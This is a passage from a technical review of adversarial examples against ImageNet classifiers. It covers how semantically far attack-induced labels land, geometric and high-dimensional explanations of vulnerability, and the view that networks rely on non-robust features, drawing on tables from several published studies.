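where depth is the number of levels below the top of the hierarchy. Suppose two dog breeds lie at depth 14 and their common ancestor at depth 13. Their similarity is 26/28, or 0.93. If a breed at depth 14 and a vehicle at depth 10 share only an ancestor at depth 3, their similarity is 6/24, or 0.25.

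Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, computed this score for all pairs of ImageNet classes. Half of the pairs score above 0.4, and 95 per cent score below 0.7. They count an attack as semantically damaging only if the old and new labels score below 0.7, so a randomly chosen wrong label would qualify about 95 per cent of the time.

A related distance appears in *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), which grades the ordinary mistakes of classifiers. For a correct class $y$ and a predicted class $y'$ with lowest common ancestor $c$, the distance is

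$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f(c)$$

Here $f$ assigns a number to each WordNet entry. If that number is the entry's depth, $D$ is the number of levels from the correct class up to the first entry that also covers the prediction. In the example above, $D$ would be 1 for the other breed and 11 for the vehicle.

These measures all apply to the label after the attack. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose including class distance in the measure of the perturbation instead. Their threat score is high when a perturbation moves the image towards training images of another class, and low for noise or blur of the same norm that leaves the object recognisable. The score can also use the WordNet hierarchy to weight movement towards a distant class differently from movement towards a closely related one.

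WordNet knows nothing about appearance, so Mopuri and colleagues add a measure of visual similarity, which they take from the network. They take the last-layer weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ of two classes and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|_2\,\|w_j\|_2}$$

If the cosine between two classes' weight vectors is high, features that raise one class's logit tend to raise the other's. The cosine is below 0.1 for 95 per cent of class pairs in GoogLeNet. Using it to explain a network's errors is partly circular, because it is computed from the weights that produce those errors. However, the four networks in the study largely agree on which classes are similar, so the values do not just reflect one training run.

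### How often the label stays within its group

The largest count comes from Ozbulak and colleagues. They took 19,025 validation photographs, attacked them with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on one network, and then read the label that a different network gave. Their seven networks were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, three older convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. This produced 289,244 examples that fooled a second network. Of the new labels, 71.1 per cent had been among that network's top five for the unaltered photograph, and 59.6 per cent among its top three. (The paper's text also gives a count for the top five, 215,717, which would be 74.6 per cent. The lower figure agrees with the separate results for the two attacks.)

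The table below shows some of their WordNet groups. The random-label column gives the share of the other 999 classes in the same group.

| Group of the original image | Classes | New label in the same group (%) | Random label in the same group (%) | New label in the original top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 | 71.3 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 80.0 |
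| Snakes | 17 | 53.1 | 1.6 | 77.1 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6 | 2.5 | 74.1 |
| Beverages | 4 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 74.3 |
| Protective coverings | 27 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 75.7 |
| Durable goods | 13 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 61.8 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 63.8 |

The feline result is stronger evidence than the canine one that attacks tend to produce related labels. Half of the attacked feline images are labeled as another feline, more than 40 times the random rate, even though there are only 12 other feline classes. A canine image is more likely to get another canine label by chance, because there are 130 canine classes.

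At the bottom of the table, hardly any attacked picture of a mechanism receives the label of another mechanism. The new labels are still not arbitrary, since 63.8 per cent of them were in the network's top five before the attack (last column). Across the groups in the table, the share of new labels that stay in the group varies from 1.6 to 84.6 per cent, while the share from the top five varies only from 62 to 80 per cent. The network's own ranking predicts the new label about equally well for dogs and for mechanisms. WordNet groups predict it well only where the classes in a group also look alike. "Mechanism" is a category of function, and two mechanisms may share no visible parts.

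These figures are limited evidence about ordinary attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues gave PGD a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255. Each attack aimed at a target label on one network, but the count uses the label from a second network, so the figures describe transfer rather than untargeted attacks on the second network. The photographs were also easy to classify, since all seven networks had to get them right. A photograph that is easy to attack can be counted many times. Canines make up 13 per cent of the photographs but 18 per cent of the adversarial examples.

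Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) avoid several of these problems in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*. They attacked ResNet-50 directly, used three validation photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, and sorted the classes into 11 WordNet groups, including dogs (130 classes) and devices (172). With these group sizes, a random wrong label would fall outside the original group about 90 per cent of the time.

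| Attack on ResNet-50 | Changed the label (%) | Moved it to another group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, untargeted | 98.3 | 35.8 |
| Iterative FGSM, untargeted | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 85.0 | 52.6 |
| Iterative, towards a random improbable class | 100.0 | 89.8 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 100.0 | 96.9 |

Untargeted iterative FGSM changed every label, but nearly 60 per cent of the new labels stayed in the original label's group. Of the 390 dog images, 336 (86 per cent) became another breed of dog, which is close to the canine figure from the transfer study despite the different method. Excluding the dog images raises the share of labels that left their group from 40.5 per cent to about 44 per cent.

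Some of the label changes between groups are also smaller than they sound. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute much of the movement between groups to confusion between devices and containers. ImageNet has separate classes for "screen" and "television", and a boundary between groups of manufactured objects will sometimes separate classes that a person would find hard to tell apart.

Mistakes on unaltered images follow a similar pattern. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), a ResNet-18 sorted images from 253 classes into ten broad groups with 96.5 per cent accuracy. A second network, which had to name the exact class, was right 71.2 per cent of the time. If it crossed group boundaries no more often than the first, only about 12 per cent of its errors were across groups. The comparison with the 40.5 per cent for attacks is rough, because the ten groups leave out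 most of ImageNet and are easier to tell apart. Still, it suggests that untargeted attacks mostly increase the network's existing confusions, and that they cross between groups more often than natural errors do.

If that is so, a better classifier's wrong labels under attack should be closer to the correct ones, and some evidence supports this. Iterative FGSM moved the label to another group for 48.0 per cent of images on AlexNet, 42.5 per cent on ResNet-18 and 40.5 per cent on ResNet-50. When Mopuri and colleagues compared four networks, ResNet-152 had the least semantic damage, but it also had the most visual confusion by the cosine measure, which is harder to explain.

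### Where the unrelated labels come from

Many of the best-known absurd labels come from targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the label. The least-likely-class attack was designed to produce such labels. Kurakin and colleagues considered older methods adequate for data sets with a few very distinct classes, where any error is large. They wrote that on ImageNet those methods "can result in uninteresting misclassifications", but this is not an estimate of how often that happens. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) mention later researchers who also regard errors such as confusing a terrier with a hound as weak, and therefore prefer targeted attacks.

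In the lower rows of the ResNet-50 table, 89.8 per cent of labels left their group when the target was chosen at random from the improbable end of the ranking, almost exactly the rate for a random label. With the least likely class as the target, 96.9 per cent did, so the class that the network ranks last is further in meaning from the picture than a random class is. The rate for the one-step version falls between these and the rate for an untargeted attack. It rarely reaches its target, but aiming away from classes similar to the original still has some effect.

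In 21.6 per cent of untargeted attacks, the new label came from rank 6 or lower. Jung and colleagues report these cases as one category, without separating rank 6 from rank 900. Some of these labels will be unrelated to the picture, but others won't be, since the twentieth guess for a picture of a beagle could easily be another hound. A class can also rank second without being closely connected to the original class in WordNet, as the mechanisms show.

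Mopuri and colleagues looked at some of these second-place labels. They used DeepFool because it causes the least semantic damage of the attacks they tested, so any label it produced that was remote in meaning would need an explanation. On GoogLeNet, it changed the label of a brain coral to "jackfruit", which had been the runner-up before the attack. The error could be expected from how the two look, since both are rounded masses with a dense, bumpy surface, but not from WordNet, where their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, about average for two ImageNet classes. The cosine between their weights is also well above the 95th percentile for class pairs. Mopuri and colleagues add that such cases are not very common, and that the top-ranked labels are usually similar in both looks and meaning.

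The surroundings can have the same effect. DeepFool changed the label of one image from yurt, the round tent of Central Asian herders, to alp. Photographs of both tend to contain open landscape and sky, and a yurt has roughly the outline of a mountain. Eggnog and mixing bowls are another such pair. Nearly every picture of eggnog includes a bowl or something like one, so the label counted as wrong may name something in the picture, as with the dog and its tennis ball.

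Universal perturbations produce unrelated labels for a different reason. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues construct one by going through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they find the smallest further change that does, add it to the pattern, and shrink the result to fit the budget. With a budget of 10/255, one pattern changed ResNet-152's label on 84.0 per cent of the validation images, which were not used to construct it.

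Since the pattern is the same for every image, it can't move each one towards its own runner-up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if most images of class $i$ received the label $j$. The graph had separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to one class, which they call a dominant label. The procedure produced these labels without anyone choosing them. Mopuri and colleagues found that after a universal attack on GoogLeNet, the labels assigned to all 50,000 validation images covered only 17 per cent of the classes. In their tests, universal perturbations caused more semantic damage than attacks made for each image, though dogs were still often labelled as other breeds of dog.

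Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so a shift in a fixed direction is likely to end in one of them. They did not measure these regions. The hypothesis would explain why so many different images get the same few labels, but not why those labels have large regions.

An attack that ignores the class scores can also produce wrong labels that don't tend to be high-ranked classes. The feature disruptive attack of Ganeshan and colleagues has no target label. At each layer of the network, it weakens activations that were above the average at their position in the image and strengthens those that were below it. They report that the new labels are highly unrelated to the old ones. On ResNet-152, the attack changed the features that enter the last layer by an average cosine distance of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for untargeted PGD with the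 same budget of 8/255 and ten steps.

The objective of the feature attack does not refer to the network's ranking of classes, so it does not favour the runner-up, and small perturbations without a target can evidently produce labels far from it in the ranking. The tendency towards probable classes therefore comes from the network's ranking combined with a loss that follows it, rather than from a limit on what small perturbations can do. The conclusion that the network matters more than the attack should be restricted to attacks on the class scores, the only ones Jung and colleagues tested.

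Finally, researchers choose which examples to show. A dog labelled as an aeroplane shows the danger of adversarial examples more vividly than a Siberian husky labelled as a malamute. Some researchers choose unrelated labels before the attack, as Liu and colleagues did when they picked targets by hand, and others may choose the most surprising results afterwards. This selection alone could make unrelated labels seem typical to readers who know the field from its illustrations. It is hard to say how much it contributes, because researchers seldom explain how they chose their pictures.

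### Perturbation size and number of steps

There seem to be no published measurements of whether untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks produce labels further in meaning from the original as the perturbation budget ε or the number of steps increases. Existing studies compare different attacks at a single setting. Measuring the effect of either variable would be easy, since it only requires recording the new label at each setting and looking up its semantic distance from the original.

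Mopuri and colleagues ran one-step FGSM and many-step PGD at 10/255 on 10,000 photographs. Both caused more semantic and visual confusion than DeepFool and their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. With DeepFool, the correct class never fell below third place, and in nearly every case the top two classes swapped. This is weak evidence that attacks that use more of their budget end on more distant classes, because DeepFool also differs in its objective and in how few classes it usually considers.

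In Jung's data, one-step FGSM and 50-step PGD under the same ℓ∞ budget gave matching labels on Inception v3 for 363 of 1,000 photographs. FGSM changed the label of only 663, so the two attacks agreed in about 55 per cent of the cases where FGSM succeeded. The comparison is rough, but the number of steps evidently affects which wrong label appears. The match count doesn't show whether the 50-step label is closer in meaning to the original label or further from it.

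Extra steps may change the label less than expected. A wrong class that gains an early lead tends to extend it, as "tiger cat" did in the earlier example, so further steps mostly strengthen the existing label. They also push the correct class down the ranking, which can make the attack look more damaging.

Ganeshan and colleagues introduced two measures that separate these effects. Jung's counts use the first, the new label's old rank. The second, the old label's new rank, shows how far the correct class has fallen. Mopuri and colleagues scored this fall on ResNet-152 at 0.02 for DeepFool, 0.19 for FGSM and 0.71 for PGD, where a higher score means a deeper fall. PGD therefore removes far more of the evidence for the correct class than one-step FGSM does. Its new label didn't necessarily come from further down the original ranking, because an attack could push "jeans" to the bottom of the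 list while the new label remained "miniskirt".

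## The view that every class boundary is close in high dimensions

An untargeted attack usually ends on a class that the network already ranked high, but a targeted attack can reach almost any class. The geometric view explains both facts. Because an image has 150,528 values, an attacker can push it across the boundary with any other class while changing each value very little. Some boundaries are nearer than others, and an untargeted attack tends to cross one of the nearest.

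### Many small changes to one score

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the argument first for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values, $w \cdot x$. Here FGSM moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \,\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, $m$ is their average absolute size and $n$ is the number of values. Suppose the average size is 0.01 and ε is 1/255. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the score can rise by 0.03. For an ImageNet picture, it can rise by 5.9.

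The paper compares this to "accidental steganography". A linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains other signals that are much stronger. In the paper, a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, was trained to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent after FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size is large for a photograph, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the weights, and to a person it doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

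Vulnerability grows more slowly with $n$ than the formula suggests, because the average weight shrinks as images get larger, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers usually set a network's initial weights so that a unit's output has the same spread however many inputs it has, which makes a typical weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The possible rise in the score then grows as $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$, so it is about 14 times larger for the ImageNet picture than for the digit, instead of 192 times.

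Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root law for untrained networks of nearly all common designs, including convolutional ones. In their experiments, the law still held after ordinary and adversarial training. It weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily, and disappeared when the penalty was strong enough. So more pixels tend to make a network more vulnerable, but training with a strong gradient penalty can counteract this.

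### The distance to each wrong class

The same reasoning gives a separate distance for each wrong class. If the network is close to linear around the image, a perturbation with budget ε can reduce the margin over class $k$ by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient. Class $k$ draws level with the correct class when the reduction equals the margin, so the budget it needs is

$$\varepsilon_k \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla (z_y - z_k)\|_1}$$

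This is DeepFool's distance estimate with an ℓ1 norm in place of the ℓ2 norm.

In an example with invented numbers, a picture of a beagle has a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 2,000 for another hound class, so reaching that class takes a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. For "toaster", the margin is 15 and the gradient norm is 2,500, so the required budget is 0.006, or about 1.5/255. Toaster is four times farther away, so an untargeted attack would normally reach the hound first, but a budget of 8/255 is still about five times what reaching toaster requires.

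The remote class is much easier to reach than its probability suggests. With these margins, "beagle" is about 20 times as probable as the hound and about three million times as probable as toaster, but the distance to a class's boundary grows only in proportion to the margin.

If the gradient norms are similar for all classes, the distances to the class boundaries follow the network's ranking of the classes, so the runner-up's boundary is the nearest. This would account for the 52 per cent of attacks in Jung and colleagues' counts that ended on the runner-up. A lower-ranked class can still have the nearest boundary if its margin is unusually sensitive to changes in the pixels, which may explain some of the attacks that ended on rank 6 or below.

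The formula ignores that a target has to overtake every other class as well as the correct one, and a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of all of them. It also ignores that the gradient changes as the image changes. To account for this change, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the margin by the largest gradient norm anywhere in a region around the image. Within that region, no perturbation shorter than the result can make class $k$ score as high as the correct class. Nobody can compute this maximum norm exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from about half a million sampled gradients.

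They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, and every attack succeeded. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations it found, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Target class | ResNet-50, estimated minimum | ResNet-50, attack | Inception v3, attack | MobileNet, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.595 | 0.603 |
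| Least likely | 0.357 | 0.767 | 0.628 | 0.837 |

On ResNet-50, the least likely class was 3.6 times as far away as the runner-up, close to the factor of four in the invented example, but only about 19 per cent farther than a random class. A perturbation of length 0.767 spread over 150,528 values changes each value by a root-mean-square average of half a step on the 255-step pixel scale, before rounding to whole steps. Iterative FGSM needed an ℓ∞ change of 0.015, or 3.8/255, to reach the least likely class. These results are the best direct support for the geometric view, because the networks have all thousand classes and even the last-ranked class is close.

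Some evidence also suggests that the linear approximation is reasonable at such distances. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, for 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small colour photographs. However, they had used an iterative attack to find the adversarial examples. The nearly linear change along each line doesn't mean that the gradient at the original image points in that direction, and one-step attacks on ImageNet almost always fail to produce a chosen label.

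### Concentration of measure

The linear argument depends on what the network computes. Another argument uses only the shape of the space, so it applies to any classifier.

On a globe of radius 1, the points that are in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it cover 55 per cent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same region covers at least 99.6 per cent. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to one, so with 1,000 coordinates a typical one is only about 0.03 in size, and nearly every point is within 0.1 of the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills half the space.

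Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classification. If the region that a classifier labels "beagle" fills less than half the space, everything outside it fills more than half, so nearly all points, including nearly all those in the beagle region, are within a short distance of the outside. This holds whatever the region's shape, because of all the regions that fill half a sphere, a hemisphere grows least when extended by a fixed distance.

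For images, the space is a cube with one dimension per colour value and sides of length 1. The theorem covers an image drawn at random from a class. With at least the following probability, the classifier either mislabels that image already or can be made to do so by a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε:

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images of the class were noise spread evenly over the whole cube, $U$ would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3 per cent for any architecture or training method. A perturbation of length 1 is tiny next to the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture, and it changes each value by about two thirds of a step out of 255.

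The theorem assumes that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, which is true for all but at most one class of any classifier. It also assumes that the density has a bound $U$ that is not too large, which is unlikely to be true for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly always have similar values, so photographs occupy a very small part of the cube. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, $U$ is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

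Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken such a surface by adding a little noise to every image and then attack the noisy images. The noise makes $U$ finite, but $U$ would still be enormous because faint noise spreads a class out very little.

The guarantee is also much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm, which most ImageNet studies use. With ε = 8/255, the formula gives about $1 - 5U$, which is below zero even for uniform noise. A better proof wouldn't help much, because some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as the bound allows.

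### Attacks at four resolutions

The theorem covers only untargeted attacks. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, extended it to targeted ones. (They also corrected the exponent in the original statement, and the formula above includes the correction.) A target's region may fill much less than half the cube. But if one extends it in all directions by a certain distance, it does fill half, and concentration of measure takes over from there. For a region with a share $V$ of the cube, an extra distance of

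$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/V)}{\pi}}$$

is enough. If each of 1,000 classes had an equal share, the extra ℓ2 distance would be about 1.5, or one step out of 255 per colour value in an ImageNet picture. Even a share of $10^{-100}$ would add only 8.6, or between five and six steps. If $V$ stays fixed while the resolution rises, the extra change per value shrinks towards zero, so a targeted attack ends up costing hardly more than an untargeted one.

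The result therefore assumes that every class region keeps at least a fixed share of the cube as dimensions are added. If a region's share halved with every added dimension, the extra change per value would stay at nearly half the full range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the average share of $m$ classes is $1/m$, but that average doesn't rule out very small regions. Most of the cube consists of noise images with no recognizable object, and a network could assign nearly all of them to a few classes.

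Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise, adjusted it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard ResNet-50, the estimate was over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. They conclude that each class region fills so much of the space that every image lies very close to every class.

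This is the strongest current version of the geometric view, but the measurement may be partly circular. The starting images were uniform noise, which varies in every direction. If a short move is enough to reach the class, the final images are still mostly noise and still vary in nearly every direction, whether the class region fills a large or small share of the cube. The experiment supports the claim that every class is close to a typical noise image, but it is weaker evidence about why.

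Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution on three image data sets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated images in 10 classes, where the task is to identify the generator. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of values changed. For each data set and resolution, they trained four architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNet, EfficientNet and a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions). Each architecture had an ordinary version and three defended versions, which used adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising, for a total of 192 networks.

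They attacked each network with a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes, and recorded the mean squared error between the original and altered images. The error needed to fool a network on 90 per cent of images fell as resolution rose. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the food photographs, the root-mean-square change fell from 0.9 out of 255 at 64 pixels to 0.3 at 400 pixels.

The comparison with targeted attacks uses the most robust network at each resolution. The table shows how many times more mean squared error the targeted attacks needed, averaged over target classes.

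| Data set | Classes | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 15 | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food | 30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| AI-generated images | 10 | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The ratios range from 2.2 to 3.9. Mean squared error grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so targeted perturbations were about 1.5 to 2 times as long in ℓ2 as untargeted ones. For the hardest target class, the ratio reached 6.5, which corresponds to a perturbation about 2.5 times as long. They found no pair of original and target classes for which the attack was practically impossible.

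The absolute gap between targeted and untargeted error shrank at every increase in resolution, as the theorem predicts. The ratio falls steadily for food, but for the AI-generated images it is higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The authors attribute this to numerical fluctuation, since the perturbations at that resolution are extremely small. They may be right, but that leaves only two data sets in which the ratio is lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

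These tasks also have 10 to 30 classes, not 1,000. Weng and colleagues found that on the thousand-class ResNet-50, a random target was about three times as far away as the runner-up, compared with 1.5 to 2 times in the other study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because most of the networks behind the lower one were adversarially trained. Still, in both studies, choosing the label multiplied the length of the perturbation by a small number.

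### Natural images fill little of the space

Attacks became easier as resolution increased, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that their data do not satisfy the assumption of bounded density. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an image. For the vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96 pixels. An image at 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so the box around a typical class fills about $e^{-80{,}000}$ of the cube.

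They had far too few photographs to measure so many directions, so they produced at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. This choice affects the exact volumes but hardly changes the conclusion. Even with the lower λ of 0.80, the guarantee would rise above zero only for perturbations that change each value by about half the full range. The perturbations that worked were hundreds of times smaller, so the theorem can't be the reason they worked.

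Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this objection further. People classify photographs robustly, so a robust classifier exists, and any general proof that adversarial examples are inevitable must fail at some point when applied to photographs. They call a class concentrated if nearly all its images lie in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. "Localised" is clearer, because concentration of measure is nearly the opposite idea. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised.

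A robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in sets that stay mostly separate after each is extended by twice the perturbation budget. It assigns each class its own set plus a border as wide as the budget, so a perturbation within the budget can't move an image from that set out of the class's region. Localisation without this separation isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set.

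In one of their examples, on a high-dimensional sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A hyperplane separates the two classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class across it. Almost none of the second class can cross, because nearly all of the sphere is far from $P$. The first class has infinite density at $P$, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for it.

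The two theorems are compatible because the first covers classes that are spread out and the second covers classes that are tightly packed and far apart. Photographs are tightly packed, but nobody has measured whether ImageNet's classes are far enough apart in the sense the second theorem requires. Pal and colleagues also prove only that a robust classifier exists under their condition, and their proof doesn't, in general, show how to find it by training.

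*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Concentration of measure implies that most points of a region lie near its edge, but photographs aren't typical points. If they all lay deep inside their class regions, the argument wouldn't apply to them, even though it would still hold for the regions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents high-dimensional geometry as a warning, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

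Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the ℓ2 length of every image and of every difference between images. They prove that the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool as before, relative to the image's ℓ2 length. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so their training was at fault. In adversarially trained networks, the tolerated perturbation doubled in length each time the width doubled, consistent with the proof.

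Shafahi and colleagues also compared images of digits, 56 by 56 pixels in size, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both sets have ten classes and almost the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072), but networks were far easier to fool on the photographs. The researchers attribute this to the photographs' greater variety, which spreads each class over more of the space.

Real photographs at rising resolution fall between these theoretical cases. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels a side gives an image 39 times as many values. If a perturbation of the same total ℓ2 length were always enough to change the label, as it would be for classes with a fixed density bound, the required mean squared error would fall 39-fold. The square-root law for gradients predicts the same fall if margins stay constant. For enlarged digits and the best possible classifier, the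 error wouldn't fall at all. In experiments with the most robust networks, the required error fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and 22-fold for AI-generated images. Dimension evidently matters in practice, but how much depends on the pictures and the task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

### Which directions lead to a boundary

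A class boundary can be very close to an image in one direction and far away in nearly all others. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured this on ResNet-50. Their attack found a small perturbation that changed the label for 94.2 per cent of the ImageNet photographs they tested. For each of these photographs, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the successful one. Only 2.5 per cent of the photographs changed label under any of them.

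High dimension explains why random perturbations fail to change the label. In $n$ dimensions, a random perturbation has a component of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any given direction, or 1/388 for an ImageNet picture. If the boundary is roughly flat, a random perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial one covers less than 3 per cent of the distance to it. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary at a fixed distance, the chance that random noise of a given length crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

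So in high dimensions a network can be sensitive in a few directions without ordinary tests revealing it, but the number of dimensions doesn't determine which directions those are. The margin-over-gradient formula doesn't determine them either, because it takes the gradient as given. It predicts that "toaster" is 1.5/255 away if the gradient norm is 2,500, but it doesn't explain why training produced that gradient, or why following it gives a pattern that looks like noise to a person but that the network classifies as a toaster.

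Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Gradients are already large before training starts, and the networks' gradients on test images differed so much from those on training images that the networks may revert to something like their initial state away from the training data. If that were the whole explanation, the sensitive directions would be largely accidental, and two networks with different initial weights should have different ones. The "steganography" comparison suggests instead that these directions carry a signal. Training gives a weight its size because the weighted pattern helped to separate the classes, so the directions that an attack follows could contain real information about the classes. They might also be side effects of how the network stores its features, if the directions for different features overlap. The distances that Weng and colleagues measured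 are consistent with all three explanations.

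## The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see

An attack finds a direction in pixel space that quickly raises the score of a wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this direction often carries real information about that class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that helps predict the label, whether it is a pair of ears or a texture too faint for people to see. If photographs contain such textures, an attacker can replace those typical of one class with those typical of another without visibly changing the animal.

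### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. One such function might measure how furry a picture looks. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho$$

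where the average runs over images $x$ and their correct labels $y$. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature is one that correlates with the label.

Now let an attacker add to each image the perturbation δ that does the most harm, out of a permitted set Δ. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label:

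$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case correlation is below zero. The attacker can therefore turn the feature into evidence for the wrong class, which harms the network more than erasing the feature would.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose every cat photograph contains the same faint grid, and every dog photograph contains its reverse. The cat grid raises half of the colour values by 1/255 and lowers the other half by 1/255. Let $f$ multiply each colour value by the sign of the cat grid at that point, average the products and multiply the result by 255. The rest of the picture nearly cancels out in the average, so $f$ is close to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and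 its correlation with the label is about 1. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 2/255 can swap one grid for the other, and the correlation falls to about −1. Changes this small would hardly affect a feature that measured the shape of the ears.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the sum. Giving a useful feature more weight lowers the training loss, whether or not the feature is robust. As in the linear argument for FGSM, many small changes add up to a large change in the score. Ilyas and colleagues also claim that the classifier has these weights because the patterns they respond to predict the class, including on new photographs.

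The alternative is that a network gives a large weight to a direction that doesn't help it classify new photographs, perhaps because it overfitted its training images. An attack along that direction would fool the network just as well, so a successful attack doesn't show which explanation is right. The same six researchers set out both possibilities in a reply to their critics (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, in *Discussion and Author Responses*). To distinguish them, they looked at what a second network could learn from the perturbations.

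### Training a network on wrong labels

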